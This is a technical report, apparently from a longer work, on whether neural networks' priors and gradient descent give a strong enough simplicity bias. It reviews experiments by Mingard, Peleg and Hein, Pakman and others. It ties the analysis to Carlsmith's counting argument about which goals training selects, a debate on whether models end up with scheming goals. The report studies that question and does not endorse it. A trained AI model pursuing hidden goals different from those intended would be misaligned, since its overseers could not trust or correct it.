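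The assumption of one bit per token suits functions that are badly wrong, but functions that are only slightly wrong are harder to rule out. Suppose a function needs 0.01 more bits per token to encode the text than the best available function does. Kimi K2's data then provide 155 billion bits of evidence against it, which is about 1 percent of what the weights can hold, so α would again have to exceed 0.99. For Qwen3-8B, the evidence is 360 billion bits, which is still more than the weights can hold. Data volume can thus explain why a very large model predicts text far better than chance without explaining the last few percent of its performance.

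The bound for a finite class of functions leads to a similar conclusion. For functions that don't fit every label, it limits the gap between training and test error to about √(b ln 2 / 2m), where b is the number of bits in the weights and m is the number of examples. If tokens were independent, Qwen3-8B's error rate in guessing the next token would differ by at most 3.6 percentage points between training text and new text. For Kimi K2, the limit would be 60 points, which is too loose to be of much use. It would fall to 15 points if one bit per weight were enough to describe the trained network. Neighboring tokens in real text depend on each other, so these figures only show the scale, and a proper guarantee has to account for that dependence.

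The comparison is also an average over all text. Suppose one token in a billion concerns some unusual situation. Kimi K2 would have seen about 15,500 such tokens, while its weights contain 16 trillion bits. If the network can vary its behavior in that situation without changing its other predictions, almost any behavior there remains possible, and the prior determines which one it learns. The same applies if developers later train the model on a few thousand examples of desired behavior, except that the relevant prior is then the one left by the earlier training.

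Within these limits, more data reduces the bias a learner needs. If the text had come from a different function that Qwen3-8B can compute, the same calculation would apply, and the data would still rule out the functions that predict the text badly. The only remaining bias is the limit on which functions the network can compute, as in classical learning theory.

### How the amount of data changes the solution

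Marty and colleagues describe a learner that weighs the length of a rule against the length of the labels given the rule. They keep the prior at its full exponential strength but drop the premise that the learner has to find a function that fits every label.

They tested their account on the task of classifying images of handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. The digit's color is a simpler but less reliable predictor of the label. In some versions, a column of pixels at the edge of the image contains one of many random watermarks, which indicates which of two groups the image belongs to. The relation between color and label is reversed between the groups, so watermark and color together determine the label exactly. To use this combination, a network has to memorize up to 200 watermarks.

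The theory predicts how many examples a network needs before it switches from color to the digit's shape. If color gives the wrong label for 20 percent of the images, a learner that relies on it needs 0.72 bits per example to correct its errors. A rule based on shape that always gives the right label needs no corrections. If that rule is 1,000 bits longer than the color rule, it takes fewer bits in total after about 1,400 examples. If color is wrong for only 2 percent of the images, the corrections take 0.14 bits per example, and the switch comes after about 7,100 examples. Marty and colleagues varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted switching points and those of small trained networks.

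The networks changed more gradually than the theory predicts, and relied partly on both features around the switching point. When the relation between digit and label was noisy, they used the digit's shape with an intermediate amount of data and the watermarks with more. A network trained on more data therefore scored better on images like those in its training set, but would do worse on images from a new group with unfamiliar watermarks.

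The correlation is weaker evidence about α than it looks, because of how Marty and colleagues measured description length. They trained the same kind of network on data where only one feature was informative, and added up its excess prediction error as the training set grew. A feature is simple on this measure if such networks learn it from few examples. The experiment usefully shows that learning speeds for separate features predict which one wins when they compete. But it can't show that α is 1, because the same kind of network being tested also defines the description language.

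In singular learning theory, the penalty on a solution grows with the amount of data. The theory describes a learner that starts with a prior over weights and updates it on n examples. When n is large, the learner favors the solution with the lowest sum of total error on the data and λ log n, where λ, the learning coefficient, measures how precisely the weights must be set to produce the solution. (This λ is unrelated to the strengths of a kernel's directions.) In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of weights, but it can be much lower if many combinations of weights give nearly the same function. With a million examples, lowering λ by 100 reduces the sum by about 2,000 bits. Critics object that a low λ needn't mean a simple function. Take a model with one weight a and the output (1 − a²) × g(x), where g is some jagged function. The model computes g at a = 0, where λ is ¼,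 and the constant zero at a = 1, where λ is ½. If both fit the data equally well, the learner favors the jagged function. The theory applies both to models that generalize well and to models that generalize badly, so it can't explain generalization without also assuming that networks give simple functions a low λ. Defenders reply that λ is meant to measure complexity relative to a given architecture. That definition is reasonable, but it means the architecture has to supply the simplicity bias.

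### Tasks where the usual bias hurts

If networks need a strong bias toward simple functions, weakening it should hurt their performance on ordinary tasks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by changing the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. They described the curve with about 50 numbers, which they adjusted until networks trained with it scored well on examples held out from training. They measured a network's complexity by how much its output goes up and down along straight lines between training inputs.

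On four standard image classification datasets, learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLUs. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended at a smooth function much like one already in wide use. Learned activations gave clearly higher accuracy when networks had to predict the class of the same images as a single number (near 7 for an image of a 7), and the better networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tables of real-world data, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap by producing sharp thresholds like those of the trees.

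The advantage was largest in arithmetic. On addition modulo 27, where sums wrap around to zero after 26, networks with a learned curve reached high test accuracy about ten times as fast as ReLU networks. The curves looked like sine waves. When scored relative to the best speed or accuracy on each task, a single curve learned on 22 arithmetic tasks together averaged 61.5 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for ReLUs.

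Teney and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of images, one from MNIST and one from CIFAR-10, with labels that could be predicted from either image. ReLU networks relied entirely on the simpler MNIST digit and did no better than chance when only the CIFAR-10 image was informative. Networks with an activation function chosen for this task made much more use of the CIFAR-10 image, but after long enough training they relied mainly on the digit.

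Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, looked for similar differences among image tasks. They adjusted the simplicity bias of CLIP models, which learn from pictures and their captions, and measured it by how strongly the models respond to coarse patterns compared with fine ones. Models with a stronger bias were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images, while those with a weaker bias were more resistant to small distortions designed to fool them. The best strength of bias therefore varies even among tasks that use the same pictures.

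These results count against a single best degree of smoothness, but they are much weaker evidence against a simplicity bias measured in bits. "Add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 27" is a very short description of a function that jumps up and down. A threshold in a table, such as "older than 65", also has a short description. ReLU networks have trouble with such functions because their prior favors smoothness, which is only one kind of simplicity. The learned curves give them a prior that suits the task better, but nobody measured whether α also changed. Teney and colleagues accept that the networks' usual bias works very well on average.

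The learned curves also show how data can supply a bias. The examples used to choose their fifty 16-bit numbers (800 bits in total) determined which functions the next network would favor. That network can learn from fewer examples, but only on related tasks.

Of these accounts, only data volume clearly lowers the exponent a learner needs, and only for behavior that the data test often. Benign overfitting and kernel alignment rely on a strong preference for certain directions, and in singular learning theory the preference depends on the architecture. The two-part account keeps α at 1. An image network with 1,000 bits of weights per label therefore still needs a strong bias of some kind, although the bias needn't follow description length. A language model with more training tokens than bits in its weights may need hardly any bias to predict ordinary text.

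## Does training supply a bias that the prior lacks?

The counting argument assumes that training picks interpolators in proportion to their prior probability. If gradient descent is also biased toward simple interpolators, the prior's bias can be weaker. Suppose the prior has an exponent of 0.7, and training multiplies each interpolator's chances by 2^(−0.3K). The combined exponent is then 1, and the learner does as well as if the prior alone had an exponent of 1. Researchers call such a bias the implicit bias of gradient descent because it comes from how the weights move and isn't part of the quantity that training minimizes.

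### The smallest weights that fit

The simplest case is a linear model with more weights than examples. A model with two weights might be trained on one example, with inputs 1 and 2 and label 5. It predicts w₁ + 2w₂, so the weights (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and infinitely many others fit. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by the inputs times a number that depends on the prediction error. Weights that start at (0, 0) can therefore move only along the direction (1, 2), where the only solution is (1, 2) itself. Its sum of squares is 5, the smallest of any solution, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

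The same happens with many examples. Gradient descent starts from zero and every step is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the final weights are too. Any other interpolator makes the same predictions on those inputs, so its weights differ from the final weights by some vector v at right angles to every training input. By Pythagoras's theorem, its sum of squared weights is larger by the squared length of v. So gradient descent from zero finds the interpolator with the smallest sum of squared weights, although the squared error doesn't penalize large weights.

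If the weights don't start at zero, gradient descent never changes the part of them orthogonal to the training inputs. When the starting weights are drawn from a Gaussian centered at zero, gradient descent therefore ends at the smallest-norm solution plus a random component left over from the start. Drawing weights from the same Gaussian prior and keeping only those that fit the training data gives exactly the same distribution. In this case, gradient descent adds a preference beyond the prior only if it starts from smaller weights than the prior would give.

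That preference can greatly affect generalization. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and 100 training examples, the inputs are independent with a variance of 1, and the squared weights of the true rule sum to 1. If training starts from zero, the expected squared error on new inputs is 0.9. If it starts from random weights whose squares also sum to about 1, the error is 1.8, and if each starting weight has a variance of 1, the error is about 901. All three solutions fit the training data perfectly.

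Classification leaves more room for such preferences, because a label fixes only the sign of the output. Guess and check stops once every sign is right, but gradient descent usually keeps pushing the outputs away from zero. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) cites a theorem by Soudry and colleagues that if a flat boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent converges to the one with the largest margin. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

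### A million trained networks

No such exact result is available for deep networks, so researchers compare trained networks with random ones that fit the same data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs to tell even digits from odd ones. They used 10,000 MNIST images, started from a million random weight settings, and stopped each run once the network fit every label. They recorded how each trained network labeled 100 test images, and counted each of the roughly 10^30 possible labelings as a different function.

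Guess and check would take far too long with 10,000 labels. Mingard and colleagues instead approximated the network by an infinitely wide one, for which a formula gives the probabilities of different outputs given the training data. They drew a million samples from this approximation. The random networks had an average error rate of 1.61 percent, and the trained ones 1.88 percent. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 99.96 percent of the random sample and 97.70 percent of the trained one. A few dozen functions made up 90 percent of each sample, and their frequencies in the two samples typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

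The agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10^30 makes it look. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, and that some images were much harder than others. Two learners that both get 98 images right and tend to misclassify the same ones will produce much the same list of functions. The low error of the random sample is better evidence for the prior, because the sample was obtained without gradient descent.

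But the random sample had to meet a stricter condition than in guess and check. The calculation treated the labels as the numbers +1 and −1 and required the outputs to match them, which excludes networks whose outputs have the right sign but are close to zero. Peleg and Hein also object that the infinite-width approximation doesn't apply to practical networks.

The two methods differed more on a harder target. After Mingard and colleagues randomized 20 percent of the training labels, the trained networks had an error rate of 13.4 percent and the random ones 5.8 percent. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3 percent of the random sample but only 24.3 percent of the trained one. Gradient descent did add a bias here, but it made the predictions worse.

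Training settings also mattered a little. With Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, the error was 1.13 percent when each step used 32 images and 2.67 percent when each used 512. Mingard and colleagues consider such differences second-order effects.

### Guess and check with a handful of images

The earlier *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compared 11 gradient methods and two others on the same image network. All 13 generalized far better than a linear model. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) replaced the optimizer with guess and check on real networks. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more space than those that don't.

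One experiment drew each weight of LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 weights, uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images after seeing between 2 and 32 examples. Even a network this small can fit the examples and misclassify all 10,000 test images, yet the random networks scored about as well as those trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

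That result depends on how the comparison is set up. The loss can keep falling after a network classifies every training example correctly, as its outputs move further from zero. Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses, after correcting for the overall size of the weights. In slides on the work, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better than guess and check without this matching, because most of the networks that guess and check finds have a high loss. For larger training sets, they used search methods that improve the weights gradually without gradients. These methods also generalized about as well as SGD, but they don't draw weights at random, so they don't directly test the volume hypothesis.

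Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 LeNets per method, each trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for guess and check. With a standard initialization, which scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3 percent. Guess and check's accuracy didn't change, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change which class gets the higher output.

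The large starting weights had made SGD effectively stop too early. They produce large outputs, so once the network labels the training examples correctly, the loss is close to zero and the gradients nearly vanish, even if the boundary is still close to some of the examples. When Peleg and Hein started well-scaled SGD from networks found by guess and check, test accuracy rose in almost every case. Those networks already fit the training data perfectly, so the improvement came from training alone.

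Peleg and Hein also criticized how Chiang and colleagues corrected for the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues divided a network's output by the product of its layers' weight norms, which depends on the network's width for reasons unrelated to its margins. With this correction, wider random networks generalized better at a given loss. When Peleg and Hein divided instead by how steeply the output changes with the input, the trend reversed.

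To avoid the problem, they based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy. Widening the network improved the accuracy of SGD but hardly changed that of guess and check. It also didn't change the probability that a random network fits the data. Adding layers lowered the accuracy of guess and check and usually that of SGD as well. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least with so few examples. The experiments stop at 32 images because the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of labels.

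### Estimating volumes by simulation

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, avoided this limit with methods from molecular simulation. They treated the weights as particle positions and the training loss as energy, and estimated how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. In four kinds of task, typical low-loss networks generally did better on test data than networks trained by SGD or similar methods. The journal version (2026) notes that the advantage is larger in narrower networks. In one example, it disappears once the network is wide enough.

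Some of the disagreement comes from what each experiment requires of a random network. Mingard and colleagues required the outputs to match the labels as numbers, Yang and colleagues looked at low losses, and Chiang and colleagues compared networks at equal loss. In all three, random networks generalized about as well as trained ones or better. Peleg and Hein accepted any network that predicted the right labels, and found that random networks generalized worse. Requiring a low loss favors confident, wide-margin solutions, so the choice of loss adds a bias to the prior even without gradient descent.

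Some of the difference remains at equal loss, though. Peleg and Hein also stopped well-initialized SGD after one pass through the data, when its losses were in the same range as those of guess and check, and the SGD networks were still more accurate than guess-and-check networks with the same loss.

### Counting binary networks

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), divided equally among ten classes. Each weight could only be +1 or −1, so "volume" meant the number of weight settings. The base network had one convolutional layer and 75,958 weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and a wider one had twice as many hidden units and 151,862 weights.

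They wanted to know how many of the 2^75,958 settings of the base network have training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. They called this number g(A, Q). A random function gets 300 ten-way labels right once in 10^300 tries, so plain sampling was hopeless. The Wang–Landau method, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy, estimates g during a random walk through the settings:

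1. Start from any setting of the weights, with the estimate of g equal to 1 for every pair (A, Q) and an update factor f of about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (between three and nine here) and compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise return to the old setting.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by f, and add one to a count of visits to that pair.
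5. When all pairs have had roughly equal numbers of visits, reset the counts, replace f by its square root and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

Each visit raises the estimate for the current pair, which makes a return less likely and pushes the walk towards rarer pairs. Suppose one pair has 1,000 settings and another has ten. An ordinary random walk would spend about 99 percent of its time on the first. If the estimates have a ratio of 100 to 1, the acceptance rule exactly offsets the difference in numbers, and the walk visits both pairs equally often. Equal visits therefore suggest that the estimates have the right ratios. Because the factor shrinks, later corrections are smaller.

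Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks at once, each on its own range of accuracies, and let walks in overlapping ranges swap settings. To save time, they considered only settings with at most five training errors and with test accuracy inside a ten-point window around the peak. The slowest run still took 645 hours.

Among the settings with no training errors, the number at each test accuracy falls off steeply on both sides of the peak, so a random interpolator would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the peak. Pakman and colleagues compared this peak accuracy with the test accuracy of networks trained with gradients. The table gives the peak in percent and how many percentage points higher the trained networks scored. "Full" means that each step used all the training images, and "SGD" means that it used a small batch.

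| Training images | Network | MNIST, random | Full | SGD | Fashion-MNIST, random | Full | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | +30.2 | +27.4 | 31.7 | +27.1 | +24.6 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | +25.7 | +16.7 | 32.4 | +21.2 | +17.5 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | +28.6 | +27.1 | 33.4 | +27.8 | +25.6 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | +16.6 | +11.7 | 62.1 | +14.4 | +7.3 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | +8.3 | +6.5 | 61.5 | +11.3 | +6.1 |
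| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | +15.4 | +14.9 | 62.0 | +15.5 | +14.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | +13.5 | +6.7 | 67.3 | +9.1 | +8.4 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | +12.6 | +7.1 | 65.6 | +5.4 | +6.8 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | +11.9 | +10.2 | 68.1 | +11.5 | +11.7 |

Gradient training is more accurate in every case, but its lead generally shrinks as the data grow. For full-batch training, the average lead is about 27 points with 30 images, 14 with 300 and 11 with 600. The lead grows between 300 and 600 images in four of the 12 comparisons, but some of these increases are probably noise, since the accuracy of the trained networks often varied by several points between runs.

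Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent dominates when data are scarce, and that the volume of good solutions matters more as the data grow. With few labels, the interpolators vary widely in quality, and training reaches unusually good ones. As labels are added, the interpolators vary less, and their typical quality moves closer to what training achieves. Mingard and colleagues saw something similar in 2020, when trained and random networks agreed more closely with 20,000 training images than with 1,000.

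The lead in percentage points also shrinks because both methods are approaching 100 percent. The ratio of their errors grows on MNIST. With 30 training images, the random base network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained on full batches, and with 600 it makes 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio for the same network falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient training also helps more than doubling the data, since every network trained on 300 images is more accurate than the typical random interpolator of 600.

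Pakman and colleagues place the experiments of Yang and colleagues among those with plenty of training data, but data size may not be the only reason their results differ. Yang and colleagues found that random solutions have a larger advantage in narrower networks, so network width could explain part of the conflict. The choice of which networks to count could also explain part of it, because Yang and colleagues looked at networks with a low loss, whereas Pakman and colleagues required only the right labels.

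### Whether networks forget how they started

In the linear example, part of the starting weights survives training unchanged. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested how far this holds in ResNets, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the usual starting weights by 25 factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and repeated each run ten times.

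With a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, SGD fit at least 99.5 percent of the training labels at every scale of the starting weights, but test accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this gap. Adam reduced it to 4.3 percentage points. A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe, which includes a high learning rate and weight decay, eliminated it and reached 94.2 percent accuracy.

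Das and colleagues explain this with a model that has two weights and predicts a × b times the input. If the learning rate is tiny, gradient descent never changes a² − b². When the model is trained to output 1 for an input of 1, weights (a, b) that start at (2, 0) end near (2.06, 0.49), whereas weights that start at (0.1, 0.1) end at (1, 1). Weight decay shrinks the difference between the squares. Ordinary SGD shrinks it too, but at a rate that depends on the square of the learning rate, so at low learning rates the starting weights affect the result for an extremely long time.

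They conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from regularization that accumulates during training, not from the network's prior, but their experiment doesn't show this. The ResNets rescale the signals in each layer to a standard size, so multiplying the starting weights by a constant hardly changes which functions random networks compute. The prior over functions was therefore about the same at every scale, and training can erase the initial scale of a network's weights without removing the bias toward simple functions.

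The experiment shows that the prior alone can't determine test accuracy. With the same architecture and data, and nearly the same prior, SGD at the same low learning rate produced test accuracies more than 26 percentage points apart. Even the worst network scored far above the 10 percent expected from guessing.

### When training changes the features

A trained network also develops features, which are intermediate quantities that later layers use, such as edges in an image. The infinitely wide networks that Mingard and colleagues sampled from have random features that don't adapt to the data. Good results from such networks on MNIST therefore don't show whether the prior would be enough on tasks where the network has to learn useful features.

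The two-input example shows how learning features can change the solution. Suppose each weight is a product a × b, and all four factors start at 0.001. Each factor grows in proportion to its current size and to its input, so the factors for the input of 2 grow exponentially twice as fast. By the time the prediction reaches 5, the products are about 0.002 and 2.5. The model therefore relies almost entirely on the input of 2, whereas the plain linear model ended with weights (1, 2). If the a factors instead start very large and the b factors start at zero, the a factors hardly move and act as fixed features, and the solution is (1, 2) again.

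Gradient descent does not explain all of this, however. A product of two random numbers is often close to zero and occasionally large, so random draws of the factors also favor solutions that rely on few inputs. Layers change both the prior and the path of training, so only a comparison with random networks of the same finite width can separate the two effects.

In some tasks, gradient descent finds worse features than random sampling of low-loss networks would. Small networks that learn modular arithmetic sometimes memorize the training examples long before they generalize, a pattern called grokking. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass. On this account, gradient methods lower the loss too quickly and get stuck in solutions that don't generalize, although typical low-loss solutions do. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026)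 finds a difference between sampled and trained networks even after they have learned the task. When the networks then had to memorize noisy data, those sampled at random from the low-loss region kept about 95 percent accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, dropped to about 75 percent. The sampled networks also used more independent directions in their weight matrices.

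### How far the prior gets on its own

The results of Pakman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the prior's share. (The calculation is an original illustration.) With ten classes, most possible labelings of the test images are right on about 10 percent of them. The share that is right on at least a fraction p shrinks by a factor of 2^D with each additional test image, where

D = p log₂(p/0.1) + (1−p) log₂((1−p)/0.9)

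D measures how strongly a learner has to concentrate on good functions, in bits per test image. For the base network on MNIST with 600 training images, random interpolators reach 75.0 percent test accuracy, which requires a D of 1.72 bits. Full-batch training reaches 88.5 percent, which requires 2.44 bits. The prior and the training labels together account for 70 percent of the trained network's concentration, and gradient descent accounts for the rest.

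Across the three networks and two datasets, the share that needs no gradient descent rises from 19 to 32 percent with 30 training images, to 63 to 79 percent with 300, and to 70 to 85 percent with 600. The same calculation for two classes gives 44 percent for the LeNets that Peleg and Hein trained on 16 images. With 10,000 images, the random networks of Mingard and colleagues did slightly better than the trained ones, so the share would be 100 percent, but only under the infinite-width approximation and the stricter condition on the outputs.

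The prior explains most of the generalization of small image networks once they have a few hundred training examples. It is unknown whether the remaining gap closes with more data, because the direct counts cover only networks with binary weights trained on at most 600 images, while ordinary image networks train on 50,000 or more.

These shares can't be converted into a change in α because they measure accuracy, not description length. The biases found in gradient descent are toward small weights and wide margins, which don't necessarily imply short descriptions. After training, the tanh networks with large starting weights, whose prior has a weak simplicity bias, generalized much worse on simple targets than networks with a stronger one. This suggests that gradient descent can't replace most of a missing simplicity bias, at least on such targets.

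## Does good generalization show what a few bits are worth?

Even if a network's prior has to fall by half with each bit for the network to generalize, a function 10 bits shorter than another need not be about 1,000 times as probable. The exponent in the counting argument is an average slope over the whole range of description lengths, from the simplest functions to tables of coin flips, which spans 128 bits in the smallest example and a million in the largest. The odds between two functions that differ by 10 or 50 bits depend on the local slope, which can be very different. This matters for the argument about goals, because by Carlsmith's rough estimate the goals in question differ by 50 bits at most.

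### A prior that falls in steps

Take a prior that ignores length within blocks of 100 bits. All functions with descriptions of 0 to 99 bits are equally probable. Each function of 100 to 199 bits is 2^100 times less probable than those, and so on:

P(f) ∝ 2^(−100 × ⌊K/100⌋)

The brackets mean "round down". This prior and the tolerance argument built on it are illustrations original to this report. Nobody proposes that real networks have such a prior. The table compares this prior with the smooth prior at α = 1.

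| Lengths of the two functions | Odds for the shorter one, smooth prior | Odds for the shorter one, stepped prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,030 and 1,050 bits | about a million to 1 | even |
| 1,010 and 1,060 bits | about 10^15 to 1 | even |
| 1,099 and 1,100 bits | 2 to 1 | about 10^30 to 1 |
| 1,000 and 2,000 bits | about 10^301 to 1 | about 10^301 to 1 |

The two priors agree about large differences in description length but disagree completely about small ones. Under the prior with blocks, saving 20 bits within a block doesn't change the probability, while saving one bit across the edge of a block multiplies it by 10^30.

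Yet a learner with the stepped prior generalizes almost as well. Each block has 2^100 times as many functions as the one before, and each of those functions is 2^100 times less probable, so every block has the same total probability. In the earlier example with a million inputs and a 1,000-bit target, the smooth prior needs about 1,020 labels to give the target as much weight as all the wrong functions combined, and the stepped prior needs about 1,113. This is the stepped prior's worst case, because a 1,000-bit function is the shortest in its block but is no more probable than the longest. For a 1,099-bit target, the stepped prior needs slightly fewer labels than the smooth one. With 10,000 labels, the prior-weighted bound limits the error on the 1,000-bit target to 7.1 percent under the smooth prior and 7.7 percent under the stepped one, so the two learners' test scores would hardly differ.

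### How much distortion goes unnoticed

The same reasoning covers distortions of any shape. As before, the target outweighs the wrong functions after m labels if its prior probability is above about 2^(−m), and at α = 1 that probability is roughly 2^(−K*). Suppose we now change the prior in any way we like before the labels arrive, but lower the target's probability by no more than d bits. The learner still finds the target as long as

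d < m − K*

The difference m − K* is slack. In the million-input example it is about 9,000 bits, which is why the average exponent has to be so close to 1. If a prior spreads the slack evenly over the 999,000 bits between the target and the longest functions, it can fall short of a full halving by only 0.009 per bit, which gives the earlier threshold of 0.991. This strict requirement on the average leaves the local slope almost unconstrained, because a prior can also use the slack all in one place. It can be completely flat for nearly 9,000 bits and have a slope of 1 everywhere else, and the learner will still succeed.

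For image networks, the slack is far more than 50 bits if the target is reasonably simple. Under the guarantee Buzaglo and colleagues proved for guess and check, each bit the target loses requires about seven extra labels at an error of 10 percent. Losing 50 bits therefore requires about 350 extra labels, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

For language models, the earlier limit on total prediction error is more suitable, since no model predicts text perfectly. Sterkenburg proves it for a predictor that averages over a pool of others. If one of them has a prior weight w, the average's total error exceeds that one's by at most log₂(1/w) bits on any sequence. Lowering w by 50 bits raises this limit by 50 bits over the entire sequence, however long it is. For a model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3 × 10^(−12) bits per token. No test of general performance could detect it. (Like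 the rest of the argument, this assumes that training behaves like an average over the prior.)

A coarse prior is more likely to fail on a small domain. In the seven-bit experiments, the learner has 64 labels and needs about 27 for a 20-bit target at α = 1, which leaves only 37 bits of slack. A prior with steps of 100 bits would fail because it would need about 100 labels. Steps of 10 bits would raise the number from 27 to about 34, and the learner would still do well. So these experiments limit how long a flat stretch of the prior can be, but they give little evidence about how much a 10-bit difference in complexity changes the prior probability.

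Samples from network priors provide more direct evidence. Mingard measured how probability falls with rank and found a smooth curve with no steps. But that curve ranks functions by probability, not description length, and the two orders can differ greatly.

### Simple functions can be improbable

Theory doesn't supply the local slope either, because the bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues apply to networks is only an upper limit on a function's probability. It implies that probable functions are simple, but it allows simple functions to be improbable, so it doesn't give the odds between two particular functions.

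In online debate about the network results, defenders offered an informal argument for the missing half. If a function takes up little of weight space, nearly every weight has to be set precisely, so the shortest description of the function may be a list of its weights, which would make it complex. Critics replied that the function may have a much shorter description that doesn't involve weights. They also noted that the ceiling would hold even for a network that could compute only linear functions. To learn arbitrary simple rules, a network also needs a floor, a minimum probability for every function of a given description length. Defenders conceded that there are exceptions. For example, copying a binary number is a very simple rule, but a fully connected network that learns it from odd numbers alone doesn't reliably copy even ones.

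A universal computer has a floor of 2^(−K), as the argument about random programs showed. In Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, the authors work out how far below the ceiling an output of a weaker machine can lie. Consider a map from n-bit inputs to outputs. We can describe any input by naming its output, which takes K bits, and then giving its position in the list of inputs that lead to that output. If the output has probability P, the list has 2^n × P entries, so the position takes n + log₂ P bits. The description can't be shorter than the input's own description length, K_in. Rearranging gives, up to a constant,

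log₂ P ≥ −K − (n − K_in)

The term in brackets is the number of bits by which the input can be compressed. An output can therefore lie Δ bits below the ceiling only if every input that produces it can be compressed by at least about Δ bits. Few inputs can be compressed that much, so the outputs at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ), which is 0.2 percent when Δ is 10.

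A random draw will therefore usually produce an output whose probability is near the ceiling. But the limit applies to total probability, not to the number of outputs, so a great many simple outputs can share that 0.2 percent. Dingle and colleagues describe two symmetric folded shapes of a short RNA molecule, each with a complexity of 21.4 bits. One is 560 times as probable as the other, a difference of about nine bits, because the rarer shape relies on isolated chemical bonds that seldom form.

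They found a similar case in a perceptron, a single-layer network, after listing all 2^24 settings of its coarsely rounded weights. One function outputs 1 only for the inputs 1000000 and 0100000, and another only for 1000000 and 0111111. The two have similar complexity, but the second is much less probable because 0111111 overlaps with many other inputs, and a weighted sum rarely separates it from all of them.

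*Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* tests how well complexity predicts which of two outputs is more probable, using 10,000 pairs of outputs from each of four maps, none of them a neural network. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Map | Pairs drawn by probability | Pairs drawn evenly from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple finite-state machine | 79% | 63% |
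| Economic time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA folding | 78% | 71% |
| Random polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

Outputs of equal complexity were common, and the test broke those ties at random, which lowers the scores. But the figures in the last column are probably too high for every map except the first, because the samples missed many rare outputs. The last column is the relevant one for two functions chosen for reasons unrelated to their probability.

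Among outputs of equal complexity, probability depends on other properties. In three of the four maps, strings that switch often between 0 and 1 tended to be exponentially rarer than strings of the same complexity that switch less. In the time series, a run of ones with a single zero in the middle was about 1,000 times less probable than a run of zeros followed by a run of ones. Growth routinely produces the second pattern, whereas the first requires a sudden collapse and recovery.

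For networks, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* cites a theorem by Jacot that gives upper and lower bounds relating a function's circuit size to the size of the network's weights. The theorem doesn't establish what share of random weight settings computes the function.

### Is the ceiling trivial?

Carlsmith suspects that even the ceiling is not very informative, and calls one summary of it "fairly vacuous". That summary proves the ceiling using a code that gives probable functions short codewords. Such a code exists for any prior, so the claim that simple functions are more probable becomes true by definition. In the stepped prior's own code, for example, all functions in a block have codewords of the same length, so each extra bit exactly halves a function's probability and the local slope α is 1 at every scale. The 20-bit saving is worth no more than before, but this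 code doesn't count it as a saving.

One reply is that the decoder has to contain the prior, because turning a codeword back into a function requires knowing which functions are probable. When we measure description length in an ordinary programming language, that information counts toward the total. A decoder for a prior built around random tables would have to include the tables, while a decoder for a network needs only the architecture and the rule for drawing weights. The ceiling therefore constrains ordinary description length, but only to within the length of those instructions, which could easily be more than 50 bits.

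Complexity measures developed independently of neural networks provide a better answer. Functions that compress well under Lempel-Ziv are far more probable in a random network than functions that compress poorly, and the same pattern holds for other measures. Carlsmith accepts that this result is more substantive.

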